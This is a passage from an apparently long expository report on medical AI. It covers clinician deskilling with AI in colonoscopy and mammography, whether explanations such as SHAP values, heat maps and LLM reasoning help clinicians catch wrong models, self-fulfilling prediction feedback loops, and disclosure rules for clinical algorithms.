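Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a Japanese centre for three years after it installed the detection software in half of its examination rooms. They compared 2,356 examinations with AI and 2,356 without, matched for patients' characteristics. In the rooms without AI, doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. The study covered only one centre, and an accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the research team included developers of the software. Three years of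 ordinary practice could also have hidden a small loss of skill.

The Norwegian study *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI software. It measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

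| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After the AI was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from those before it was introduced. This is only partly reassuring for the less experienced group, because they had about 17 months of extra practice between the first and last phases, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the earlier odds, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The low end of that interval corresponds to a fall from 28% to about 23%, so the study can't rule out a loss nearly as large as the one in Poland.

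The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade after the software is withdrawn. That would fit a lapse of attention on days without AI, while a real loss of skill should last longer. The studies also measured different outcomes. The Norwegian study did not count polyps under 5 millimetres, so it would have missed a decline confined to the smallest growths. Judging by the Polish figures for advanced adenomas, the decline may have been in less serious growths.

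Mori worked on both studies. The Polish team has called for randomized crossover trials, in which each doctor would work with AI for one period and without it for another, in random order.

### Mammography, before and after modern AI

Researchers studying colonoscopy have mostly looked at how clinicians perform with the software off, while breast cancer screening programmes have tested how clinicians perform with software on. The screening results have changed over time.

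The first CAD program for mammography was approved in 1998, according to AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography*, but some studies found that it did not improve radiologists' accuracy. Its label stated that it did not increase "the potential for missed lesions" when used as directed. Povyakalo's results appear to contradict that. In AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers*, Alberdi, who worked on the same analysis, says of the readers that "the computer was biasing people's decisions" even though CAD had no net effect on detection.

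Current software did much better in a Swedish randomized trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without AI (Gommers and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). False alarms did not increase, and earlier results from the trial had shown a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading workload. The trial supports the 2017 argument by McDonald and colleagues that the failings of an old CAD program were weak evidence of what better software could do.

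The rise in sensitivity came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were 12% less common with AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. Suppose the two groups were the same size and the group without AI had 100 cancers, 74 found at screening and 26 between rounds. A 12% reduction would bring the 26 down to 23. Since cancers found between rounds made up 19.5% of the AI group's total, that group would have had about 118 cancers, 95 of them found at screening. Screening would therefore have found about 21 more cancers with AI, but only about three fewer would have appeared before the next round. Some of the other 18 would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused symptoms.

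The trial compared two ways of running a screening programme. It did not measure deskilling, or test how well the radiologists would read mammograms alone after a year or two with AI. If the same radiologists read for both groups, the Polish team's argument about comparison groups would also apply, and some of the difference could come from worse reading without AI. The average result does not show what happened when the software was wrong. Radiologists could have missed some cancers because of it and still found more overall, as with the residents reading heart traces.

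A direct test would be fairly simple. Radiologists could read a set of old mammograms without help before their hospital introduces AI, and a comparable set, also without help, a year later. Radiologists at a hospital that had not introduced AI could read the same two sets for comparison.

### Which skills are worth keeping

Some loss of skill may be acceptable. In a letter about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". If software reliably spots polyps, a doctor can spend more effort on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each growth. They think this shift is unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is unavailable or misleading.

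In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System, recalls worrying that surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic methods would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

A keyhole surgeon can usually see that an operation is going badly, but a radiologist may get no sign that the software has missed a tumour. To notice the miss, the radiologist needs the same image-reading skill that the software has made less necessary. Doctors therefore have more reason to keep this skill than to keep a technique that a better one has replaced.

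Trainees may never acquire the skill. Lenharo reports a randomized experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards on what they had learned, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The less experienced Norwegian doctors showed no such harm, but all of them had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began.

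Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate audits of doctors' results with and without it. Another idea, which AuntMinnie reports from a small mammography study, is to hide the computer's marks at first so that radiologists have to search the image themselves. That might reduce both automation bias and deskilling, though it would use up some of the time the software saves. None of these measures has yet been shown to preserve skill over years of use, and Mori told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

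## Whether explanations help clinicians notice a wrong model

One proposed remedy for automation bias is to show clinicians why a model gave its answer, so they can reject the advice when the reason is bad. For a black box, the reason has to come from a post hoc explanation. Developers often use Shapley values for models that take lists of features and heat maps for those that take images.

### Dividing a prediction among its features

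Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. In a risk model, they take the difference between a patient's estimated risk and the average estimate, and divide it among the patient's features. The method reveals the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the estimate, and averages that feature's changes over every possible order.

Suppose a black-box model predicts an average risk of 10%, but 40% for an 85-year-old with low blood pressure. The estimate is 14% if the method reveals only the patient's age, and 20% if it reveals only the blood pressure.

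| Order | Points for age | Points for low blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | 14 − 10 = 4 | 40 − 14 = 26 |
| Blood pressure first | 40 − 20 = 20 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 12 | 18 |

The doctor sees 12 points for age and 18 for low blood pressure, which together make up the 30-point difference between 10% and 40%. With 46 features, as in the pneumonia data, there are about 70 trillion combinations of revealed and hidden features, so programs such as SHAP usually avoid evaluating every one. *Three-stage intelligent support of clinical decision making* describes a typical use, a 2020 diabetes model whose SHAP plot showed physicians how much each factor had contributed to a prediction.

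Without the information about blood pressure, the estimate would be 26 points lower, but a doctor could easily misread these numbers and assume it would be 18 points lower. The two figures differ because much of the risk comes from the combination of old age and low blood pressure, and the method has split that combined risk between the two factors.

The explanation can also attribute risk to a feature that the model does not use. For example, a model that uses only wheezing might give a risk of 6% to patients who wheeze and 11% to everyone else. A fifth of patients wheeze, so the average risk is 10%. If the patients who wheeze in the records are exactly the patients with asthma, the explanation could attribute their below-average risk to asthma, even though the model does not use it.

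To hide a feature, the program has to fill in some value for it. If it takes values from similar patients, revealing asthma also reveals the wheezing, and the two features get −2 points each. A doctor would read that asthma had lowered the risk, although the model ignores asthma. If the program instead takes values from patients chosen at random, asthma gets 0 and wheezing gets −4. That describes this model correctly, but the program has to run the model on patients who wheeze but don't have asthma, and the records contain none. A more complicated model could make strange predictions for such patients, and those predictions would affect the explanation.

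### Colouring an image

One way to make a heat map is to calculate how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. A variant called SmoothGrad does this for many copies of the image with random noise added, and averages the results.

A map that colours the parts of an X-ray where a slight change would alter the model's score can miss something the model depends on. Suppose a network's pneumonia score rises with the brightness of a metal marker until the brightness reaches 100, and then stays level. If the marker in a particular X-ray has a brightness of 200, changing it slightly doesn't affect the score, so the map leaves it uncoloured, even though erasing the marker would lower the score.

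Even when a map is accurate, the reader has to work out which features of the coloured area the model used and whether they are good evidence.

### Testing clinicians with deliberately biased models

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a wrong model. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states for an online experiment. Each participant was to read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, a severe breathing problem. The descriptions included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause, and a patient could have more than one.

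The first two cases came without a model's advice. The next six came with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from models the team had deliberately biased. According to The Hospitalist, the last case came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The team randomly assigned 226 participants to see heat maps alongside the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

One biased model rated anyone aged 80 or over as highly likely to have pneumonia. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows a heat map from this model that highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Michael Sjoding, one of the researchers, explained in Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) that another model tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight people and that its heat map highlighted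 body fat. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team thought these explanations were obvious and expected participants to notice the problem.

Without a model, participants made the correct judgement 73.0% of the time.

| Advice | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
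| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased predictions caused about one extra wrong judgement in every nine, mostly by leading clinicians to diagnose diseases that patients did not have. Adding heat maps to the biased predictions raised accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the maps might have lowered accuracy slightly or reversed more than half of the loss. Either way, clinicians who saw the maps were still less accurate on average than they would have been without a model.

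Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians must understand both what a heat map is and what this one shows. To see from a coloured spine that the model may be relying on age, a clinician has to know that the colours mark the model's evidence and that bones lose density with age. A clinician might also blame the odd colouring on a bad heat map and go on trusting the prediction. The participants were relatively young, with a median age of 34, and answered a web survey, so clinicians treating real patients might behave differently.

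A second experiment, reported in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, tested heat maps with an ordinary model. Thirty-five neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the model's predictions and 88.5% once they also saw SmoothGrad maps. Adding the maps did not improve accuracy significantly over the predictions alone.

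### Models that people could read

Clinicians might catch more errors if they could read the model itself rather than a heat map. The best evidence on this comes from outside medicine. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked members of the public to estimate the sale prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression.

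The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some saw the model's formula, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom, and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight features. Another group had no model. Participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, so they understood it better. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box, even though following the model would have made their estimates more accurate.

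The last two apartments were a test of whether people would notice a large mistake by the model. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it did not account for the ratio of bedrooms to bathrooms. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this prediction than people who could not. On the other, a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the formula made larger errors than people with the black box, and people with no model made the smallest errors. A repeat with 750 new participants and prices typical of the whole United States gave much the same results.

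Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people overlooked the strange layout because the formula gave them too much to look at. In a third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those with the formula then corrected the model's mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In a fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual. People with the formula again did worse when there was no note, but the difference almost disappeared when there was one.

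The participants were lay people pricing apartments, and a doctor knows far more about pneumonia than they did about property. Still, the experiments are unusually good at isolating the effect of showing the formula, because everything else about the advice was the same. They also suggest that the asthma rule was easier to catch because the Pittsburgh doctors considered it by itself at a project meeting, with no patient to assess and no prediction to accept or reject.

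Hegselmann and others tested doctors on additive models in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (2020). Reading the curves well matters, but it doesn't ensure that a doctor will notice a wrong model. A doctor could correctly read the pneumonia model's score for a normal heart rate without realising that no patient data supported it.

### Language models that explain their advice

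Large language models can give explanations in ordinary prose, which is easier to follow than a heat map. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups, who all diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and scans. One group worked alone, and the other three had advice in different formats from GPT-4, which was already an old model.

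| Advice | Gain over no advice (percentage points) | How often radiologists gave the model's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5.0 (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 2.5 (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 | 30% |

(The ranges depend on whether the explanation was also wrong.)

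With step-by-step reasoning, radiologists followed wrong advice less often than with the list of five diagnoses, but about as often as with a diagnosis alone. Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that such reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors therefore holds only for the first comparison. Compared with a diagnosis alone, reasoning made radiologists somewhat more likely to accept correct advice, at least when the accompanying explanation was flawed.

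GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, compared with 75%), which could account for part of the gain. The advantage of reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But reasoning had no significant effect among the cases where the model's accuracy was the same in every format. The experiment is good evidence that the step-by-step format improved diagnosis overall, but the evidence that it helped anyone notice a mistake is weak.

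Citations are another kind of explanation, since they let a doctor check the advice against a source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians questions about skin disease. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could revise their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

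When the physician had been right and the model was wrong, physicians who saw no support for the model in the sources kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought a source supported the model kept theirs in only 8 of 23.

The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so a wrong answer that seems to have support may also be more believable in other ways. Trusting the citations was generally reasonable, since the model was right on 93% of the questions where most raters saw support and 66% of the others. But a doctor who relies on citations in this way will have the most trouble noticing a wrong answer when its source is convincing.

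### Catching bad advice without an explanation

Clinicians can sometimes improve on poor advice even when it comes without an explanation. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), 228 critical care physicians chose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with complicated sepsis. An expert panel had rated every possible choice beforehand. Always following the model's single recommendation would have given the best treatment only 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw that recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for physicians without advice, though this difference was not statistically significant.

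When the recommendation was poor, physicians often picked a treatment one step away from it, and those choices were usually better. A few said the advice had made them think harder about the patient. But physicians also moved towards the exact treatment recommended by about the same amount whether it was good or bad, so they had not simply learned to tell good advice from bad. Physicians who saw a list of treatments to avoid did worse than those who saw the single recommendation, choosing the best treatment 42.9% of the time.

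If clinicians cannot reliably spot wrong predictions, the software could hide those that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians, again using cases of acute respiratory failure. Wrong predictions cut the accuracy of treatment decisions from 62% to 50%. When the software hid them and displayed a message that the model "defers to you", accuracy partly recovered. But clinicians then left more patients untreated who needed treatment than they did without a model. They may have taken a hidden prediction as a sign that the disease was absent, although they had confirmed beforehand that it was not one. The test also favored hiding predictions, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which ones to hide.

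### Do explanations give false reassurance?

Critics had expected results like these. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to produce trust, transparency or less bias in decisions about individual patients. They would prefer hospitals to rely on thorough validation. Ghassemi also worries that people see an AI system with explanations as more trustworthy even when it is less accurate, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*.

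Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, make a similar case to regulators. Because a post hoc explanation only approximates the black box, users get what they call "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they know how the model works. Changing a few pixels in an image may produce a very different explanation. The explanation may also mislead someone investigating the cause of an accident. They add that people tend to turn explanations into neat stories, which can make them overconfident.

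They propose instead to test how a system performs when its intended users use it, with clinical trials for at least some of the riskier devices. They compare medical AI to drugs, which many doctors prescribe without knowing how the trials behind them were designed. They would also let users change the inputs and see how the output changes. They exempt intelligible models from their criticism and prefer them where fairness is at stake, for example in deciding which patients get a limited number of dialysis machines.

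The experiments support part of this criticism. Heat maps did not protect clinicians from the biased models, but they also did not visibly worsen the models' effect, as we would expect them to if explanations made people trust bad predictions more. The clearest sign of false reassurance comes from Chanda's study, in which physicians gave up correct answers because a citation seemed to support a wrong one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, similarly concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally increase trust in wrong advice.

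Defenders of explanations can reply that heat maps are a poor example, and that the radiologists in Spitzer's study did better with step-by-step reasoning than with a diagnosis alone. Explanations may be useful because they lead doctors to accept more good advice, even if they don't help doctors catch more errors. That is a fair argument for including explanations in a product that has done well in trials, but not for a regulator to accept explanations in place of trials, because the benefit depends on the advice usually being right.

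### The developer's audit and the bedside

Babic and colleagues make an exception for researchers, who may find explanations useful for forming hypotheses and improving a system. Developers have advantages over a clinician at the bedside. If a shortcut affects one X-ray in 20, a developer who looks through 200 heat maps will see about ten strange ones and may notice what they have in common. A clinician may see only one, while treating other patients and having a decision to make. The developer can also test a suspicion by editing the images, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the COVID-19 detectors, and then change the model, whereas the clinician can only accept or reject its advice.

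The Michigan group's *Combining chest X-rays and electronic health record (EHR) data using machine learning* (2021) describes a model that diagnoses the causes of acute respiratory failure. Its developers noticed that the model focused on pacemakers when it diagnosed heart failure, and warned that it might perform poorly for patients without a pacemaker.

A clinician would have been unlikely to discover this. When a heat map highlights a patient's pacemaker, it looks like reasonable evidence of heart disease. The patients most at risk from the flaw are those with heart failure and no pacemaker, so their X-rays have no pacemaker to highlight.

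Developers are also better placed than doctors to check an intelligible model. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) includes an explainable boosting machine that still had 67 single-feature curves after its developers had selected and inspected them. A team can work through that many in an afternoon, but a doctor cannot do so for each patient.

Developers can pass on what they find as a specific warning, for example that a low score for heart failure is less reliable in a patient without a pacemaker. The note about unusual apartments worked roughly this way, by directing attention to cases where the model was likely to fail. None of these clinical experiments tested such a warning.

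## Predictions that change the outcomes they predict

When clinicians act on a model's advice, they also change the records that hospitals later use to judge and retrain the model. The asthma pattern came from care that patients received before any model existed. Once a hospital uses a model, the model's predictions influence who gets treated, and so who survives.

A prediction that changes treatment can distort the records in opposite ways. If a warning leads to good treatment, the patient survives and the warning looks like a false alarm. If a poor prognosis leads doctors to withhold treatment, the patient dies and the prognosis looks correct.

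### When a warning works

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 200 of whom show a sign of serious illness. With usual care, 40% of those 200 die, as do 5% of the others. A model predicts exactly these risks. The hospital then gives extra treatment to everyone with a predicted risk of at least 25%, which halves their death rate.

| | Usual care | Extra treatment for flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
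| Deaths among the 200 flagged | 80 (40%) | 40 (20%) |
| Deaths among the other 800 | 40 (5%) | 40 (5%) |
| AUC | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Because this model gives only two different scores, its AUC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. Under usual care, it flags 80 of the 120 patients who die (67%) and leaves 760 of the 880 survivors unflagged (86%). The extra treatment it prompts saves 40 lives but lowers these figures to 40 of 80 (50%) and 760 of 920 (83%), so the AUC falls. Calibration also gets worse, since the model predicts 80 deaths among flagged patients and only 40 occur.

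If the hospital retrains the model on the new records, it will estimate a 20% risk for the 200 sicker patients. That is below the threshold, so staff will stop the extra treatment and the number of deaths will return to 80.

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh gave an early warning in 2019 that prognostic models would be "victims of their own success", because acting on a prediction can change the outcome. James Liley and others analysed what happens when such models are retrained in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020). They use the term "naive model replacement" for fitting a new model to records collected while the old one was in use, as if nobody had acted on its predictions.

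Including older records when retraining a model helps for a while. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, cites a finding that models retrained on the full history withstand these loops better than models retrained on recent data alone. In the example, the risk over one year of usual care and one year of extra treatment would average 30%, so staff would keep giving the sicker patients extra treatment. After four years of it, the average would fall to 24%, and staff would stop the extra treatment.

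Akhil Vaid and others estimated the possible damage in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023). They used 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston, and simulated what would happen if clinicians followed the models' warnings more or less often and the treatments worked more or less well. With sensitivity fixed at 90%, they found that:

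- A model predicting death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining.
- A model predicting death lost 8% to 15% if developers built it after the hospital had started using a different model, which predicted acute kidney injury.
- When both models ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes the first two results as shares of the original specificity. On that reading, a model that started with a specificity of 80% would fall to between 49% and 73%. Among 1,000 survivors, false alarms would rise from 200 to between about 270 and 510.

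The second result means one team's model can cause this problem in another team's model. If kidney warnings lead to treatment that saves lives, the records will show patients with early kidney trouble surviving, and a new mortality model trained on those records will underestimate the danger of those signs.

The ranges are wide because they depend on how often clinicians follow the advice and how well the treatment works, which hospitals rarely know beforehand. The simulation covered only yes-or-no predictions from tables of intensive-care data. Vaid and his co-authors conclude that no method of updating seems to work in every case.

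### When a poor prognosis comes true

The opposite loop is harder to notice because the model's accuracy can improve while patients do worse. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. A hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer, but wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then gives radiotherapy only to the patients likely to live longest, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now treats the wrong patients.

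With invented numbers, the effect could look like this:

| | Radiotherapy for everyone | Radiotherapy for slow tumours only |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors among 500 with slow tumours | 300 (60%) | 300 (60%) |
| Survivors among 500 with fast tumours | 200 (40%) | 100 (20%) |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The new policy causes 100 more deaths within six months, yet the AUC rises because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart.

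Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple setting with one treatment and a model that uses one yes-or-no feature. The hospital used to treat everyone or no one, and now treats only patients whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold. The mix of patients stays the same. They call a model and its threshold "self-fulfilling" if the AUC stays the same or rises after the hospital starts using them, and "harmful" if some group does worse than under the old policy.

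If the hospital treats only the patients with the better prognosis and the treatment harms neither group, the AUC cannot fall. If the hospital previously treated everyone, the policy also harms the patients who lose a treatment that was helping them. Neither condition depends on the model's accuracy on the old records, so even an excellent external validation does not show that using the model will help.

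In this setting only one group's treatment changes, so what a change in AUC means depends on what the hospital did before:

| Patients treated under the model | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those expected to do well | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Those expected to do well | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
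| Those at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The hypothetical hospital whose warnings succeeded belongs in the last row, where a falling AUC is a good sign, at least if the hospital's extra treatment was new. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this possibility gives a new way to interpret poor results such as the Michigan test of Epic's sepsis alert, but they offer no evidence that it explains that result.

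They also ran simulations with a range of treatment effects. Some harmful models had rising AUCs even when the effects were not extreme, and some AUCs rose by more than 0.1. But few hospitals treat everyone or no one, and the mix of patients rarely stays the same. The paper recommends using the table only to look for harm after a hospital has introduced a model without a proper evaluation.

Calibration is more informative in the radiotherapy example. The model predicted that 40% of patients with fast tumours would survive, but only 20% did, which should prompt an investigation. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model in their setting can be well calibrated both before and after its introduction only if it changed no one's treatment, or changed treatment just for patients whose outcome did not depend on it. They conclude that such a model is useless for decisions.

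That conclusion is too strong when a treatment has drawbacks that the predicted outcome doesn't include. If the hospital had withdrawn radiotherapy only from patients with slow tumours, survival would have stayed at 60% and 40% and the model would have stayed calibrated, but 500 people would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did not affect their survival.

Retraining removes the clue that calibration provides, because a new model would predict 20% survival for fast tumours and match the records. It would also support the policy that caused the deaths. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a similar hypothetical case involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model gives patients with severe lung failure and a past stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital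 offers ECMO only to patients whose predicted chance is 10% or higher. These patients die without it, and the retrained model predicts a 0% chance. If ECMO later improves enough to save some of them, the hospital's records will not show it.

### Coma and the withdrawal of life support

The nearest real example is the care of patients who remain in a coma after cardiac arrest. According to *Combination strategy for prognostication in patients undergoing post-resuscitation care after cardiac arrest*, the most common cause of death in this group is withdrawal of life support because doctors predict a poor neurological outcome. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021) explain in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* that these predictions are hard to check because, if doctors withdraw treatment after a test indicates severe brain damage, the patient dies whether the test was right or wrong.

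One established test checks whether signals from a stimulated nerve reach the brain. Mertens and colleagues cite an estimate that it wrongly predicts a poor outcome for 7.7% of patients who could have a good one. Suppose 100 patients would recover with continued treatment, but the test predicts a poor outcome for eight of them. If doctors withdraw treatment from those eight, the patients die, and all eight predictions look correct in the records. The other 92 recover as predicted, so the test appears to make no such mistakes.

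These hidden errors can also distort the evaluation of a newer test. If the newer test correctly predicts that one of the eight would recover, but doctors withdraw treatment because of the older test, the study will count the newer test as wrong. Withholding the newer test's results from doctors keeps its predictions from becoming self-fulfilling, but doesn't prevent this problem. That precaution seems uncommon, since Mertens and colleagues cite a review in which only 9 of 73 studies reported it.

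Researchers could find the errors by continuing treatment for everyone, but some patients would then survive in the condition they or their families wanted to avoid. Mertens and colleagues therefore think good care often requires acting on the prognosis, even though doing so removes the evidence of whether it was right. Some studies avoid the problem because they took place where law, religion or culture rules out withdrawing treatment. They confirm that false predictions occur, but patients and care there may be too different for the studies to provide an exact error rate for other hospitals.

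There is less evidence on deployed risk models. Earlier research on head injuries found that computer predictions led doctors to use certain treatments more in patients expected to do well and less in patients expected to do badly. This change in treatment is the first step of a self-fulfilling loop, but the research does not show that it caused any deaths. The proofs and simulations show that both loops can occur, and the coma research indicates that hidden errors are very likely in that field. No one knows how often either loop affects the models hospitals now use.

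### Breaking the loop

The easiest remedy is to record each score, whether a clinician saw it, and what treatment followed. The University of Michigan's release about Vaid's simulation, *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, stresses the need to track which patients a model's predictions affected. Balcarcel and colleagues add that if clinicians followed most of the warnings and accuracy then fell, the model may be succeeding. But a record of treatment does not show what would have happened without that treatment.

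A hospital can learn that by withholding scores from a random group of patients. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that updating a model safely requires current data from patients treated without it. Older data cannot fully replace this, because medicine changes. But patients in the group lose any benefit the model brings. In the first example, a random tenth of the 1,000 patients would include about 20 of the sicker ones, and without scores eight of them would die instead of four. Twenty patients are also too few for a precise estimate, so the hospital would have to keep withholding scores for some time.

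Another approach is to predict risk under a stated treatment. For a patient with a fast-growing tumour, such a model would show a 40% chance of survival with radiotherapy and 20% without. For a patient with a slow-growing tumour, it would show 60% either way, so a doctor could see that only the first patient would benefit from radiotherapy.

Developers can sometimes estimate these figures from ordinary records by giving more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for people like them. Suppose doctors treated 80 of 100 fit patients but only 20 of 100 frail ones:

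| | Fit | Frail | Simple average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival if treated | 60% of 80 | 30% of 20 | 54% | 45% |
| Survival if untreated | 40% of 20 | 10% of 80 | 16% | 25% |

Treatment appears to raise survival by 38 percentage points in the simple averages, but 18 of those points arise because the treated patients were fitter. The weighted method counts each patient as 1 divided by their chance of getting the treatment they got. A treated fit patient counts as 1/0.8, or 1.25, and a treated frail patient as 1/0.2, or 5. Both averages then describe an equal mix of fit and frail patients, and they differ by 20 points, the correct effect for each group.

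This works only if the records show who was frail and if both the treated and untreated groups include some patients of each kind. The hospital in the radiotherapy example had treated everyone, so its records could not show how patients with fast tumours would do without treatment. It would have needed a trial or data from elsewhere.

A cluster-randomized trial, in which some wards or hospitals get the model and others do not, directly tests whether using the model helps patients. Measuring accuracy is a poor substitute, partly because an accurate alert can come too late. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) illustrates this by simulating patients whose treatment fails if it starts too late. In the simulation, standard accuracy measures did not show how many bad outcomes each alert would prevent.

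Trials are expensive and can take years, and Balcarcel and colleagues warn that the model may be out of date by the end. Van Amsterdam and colleagues still consider trials the best test. Trials are most clearly justified when a low score could lead doctors to withhold treatment, because the resulting harm can make the model look accurate in routine monitoring. A trial does not make later retraining safe, so hospitals would still need records of who was flagged and treated.

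### What a reader of the model would see

With an additive model, a reviewer can compare the terms before and after retraining. In the first example, the sign of serious illness adds 2.54 to the log-odds of death in the original model and 1.56 in the retrained one. A careful reviewer would ask why the term shrank. The cause could be successful treatment, milder illness or a change in how staff recorded the sign, and the model alone cannot show which.

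In the radiotherapy example, a fast-growing tumour lowers the log-odds of survival by 0.81 at first and by 1.79 after retraining. Neither number would look wrong to doctors, who know that such tumours are aggressive. Unlike the asthma rule, a self-fulfilling prediction tends to match what doctors believe. To find the harm, a reviewer would need to know who received radiotherapy before doctors used the model and how well it worked for them, which the formula doesn't show.

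## Rules that require disclosure about clinical algorithms

A model's formula does not show who received radiotherapy before the model came into use, or why its developers chose the outcome it predicts. A hospital may find out only if a law or contract requires the developers to disclose this information. In the United States, a federal rule has required such disclosure since January 2025 for predictive tools sold with patient record systems, but that requirement ends on 28 December 2026. In the European Union, the AI Act will require it for many medical systems, most of them only from August 2028.

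### Thirty-one facts about each tool

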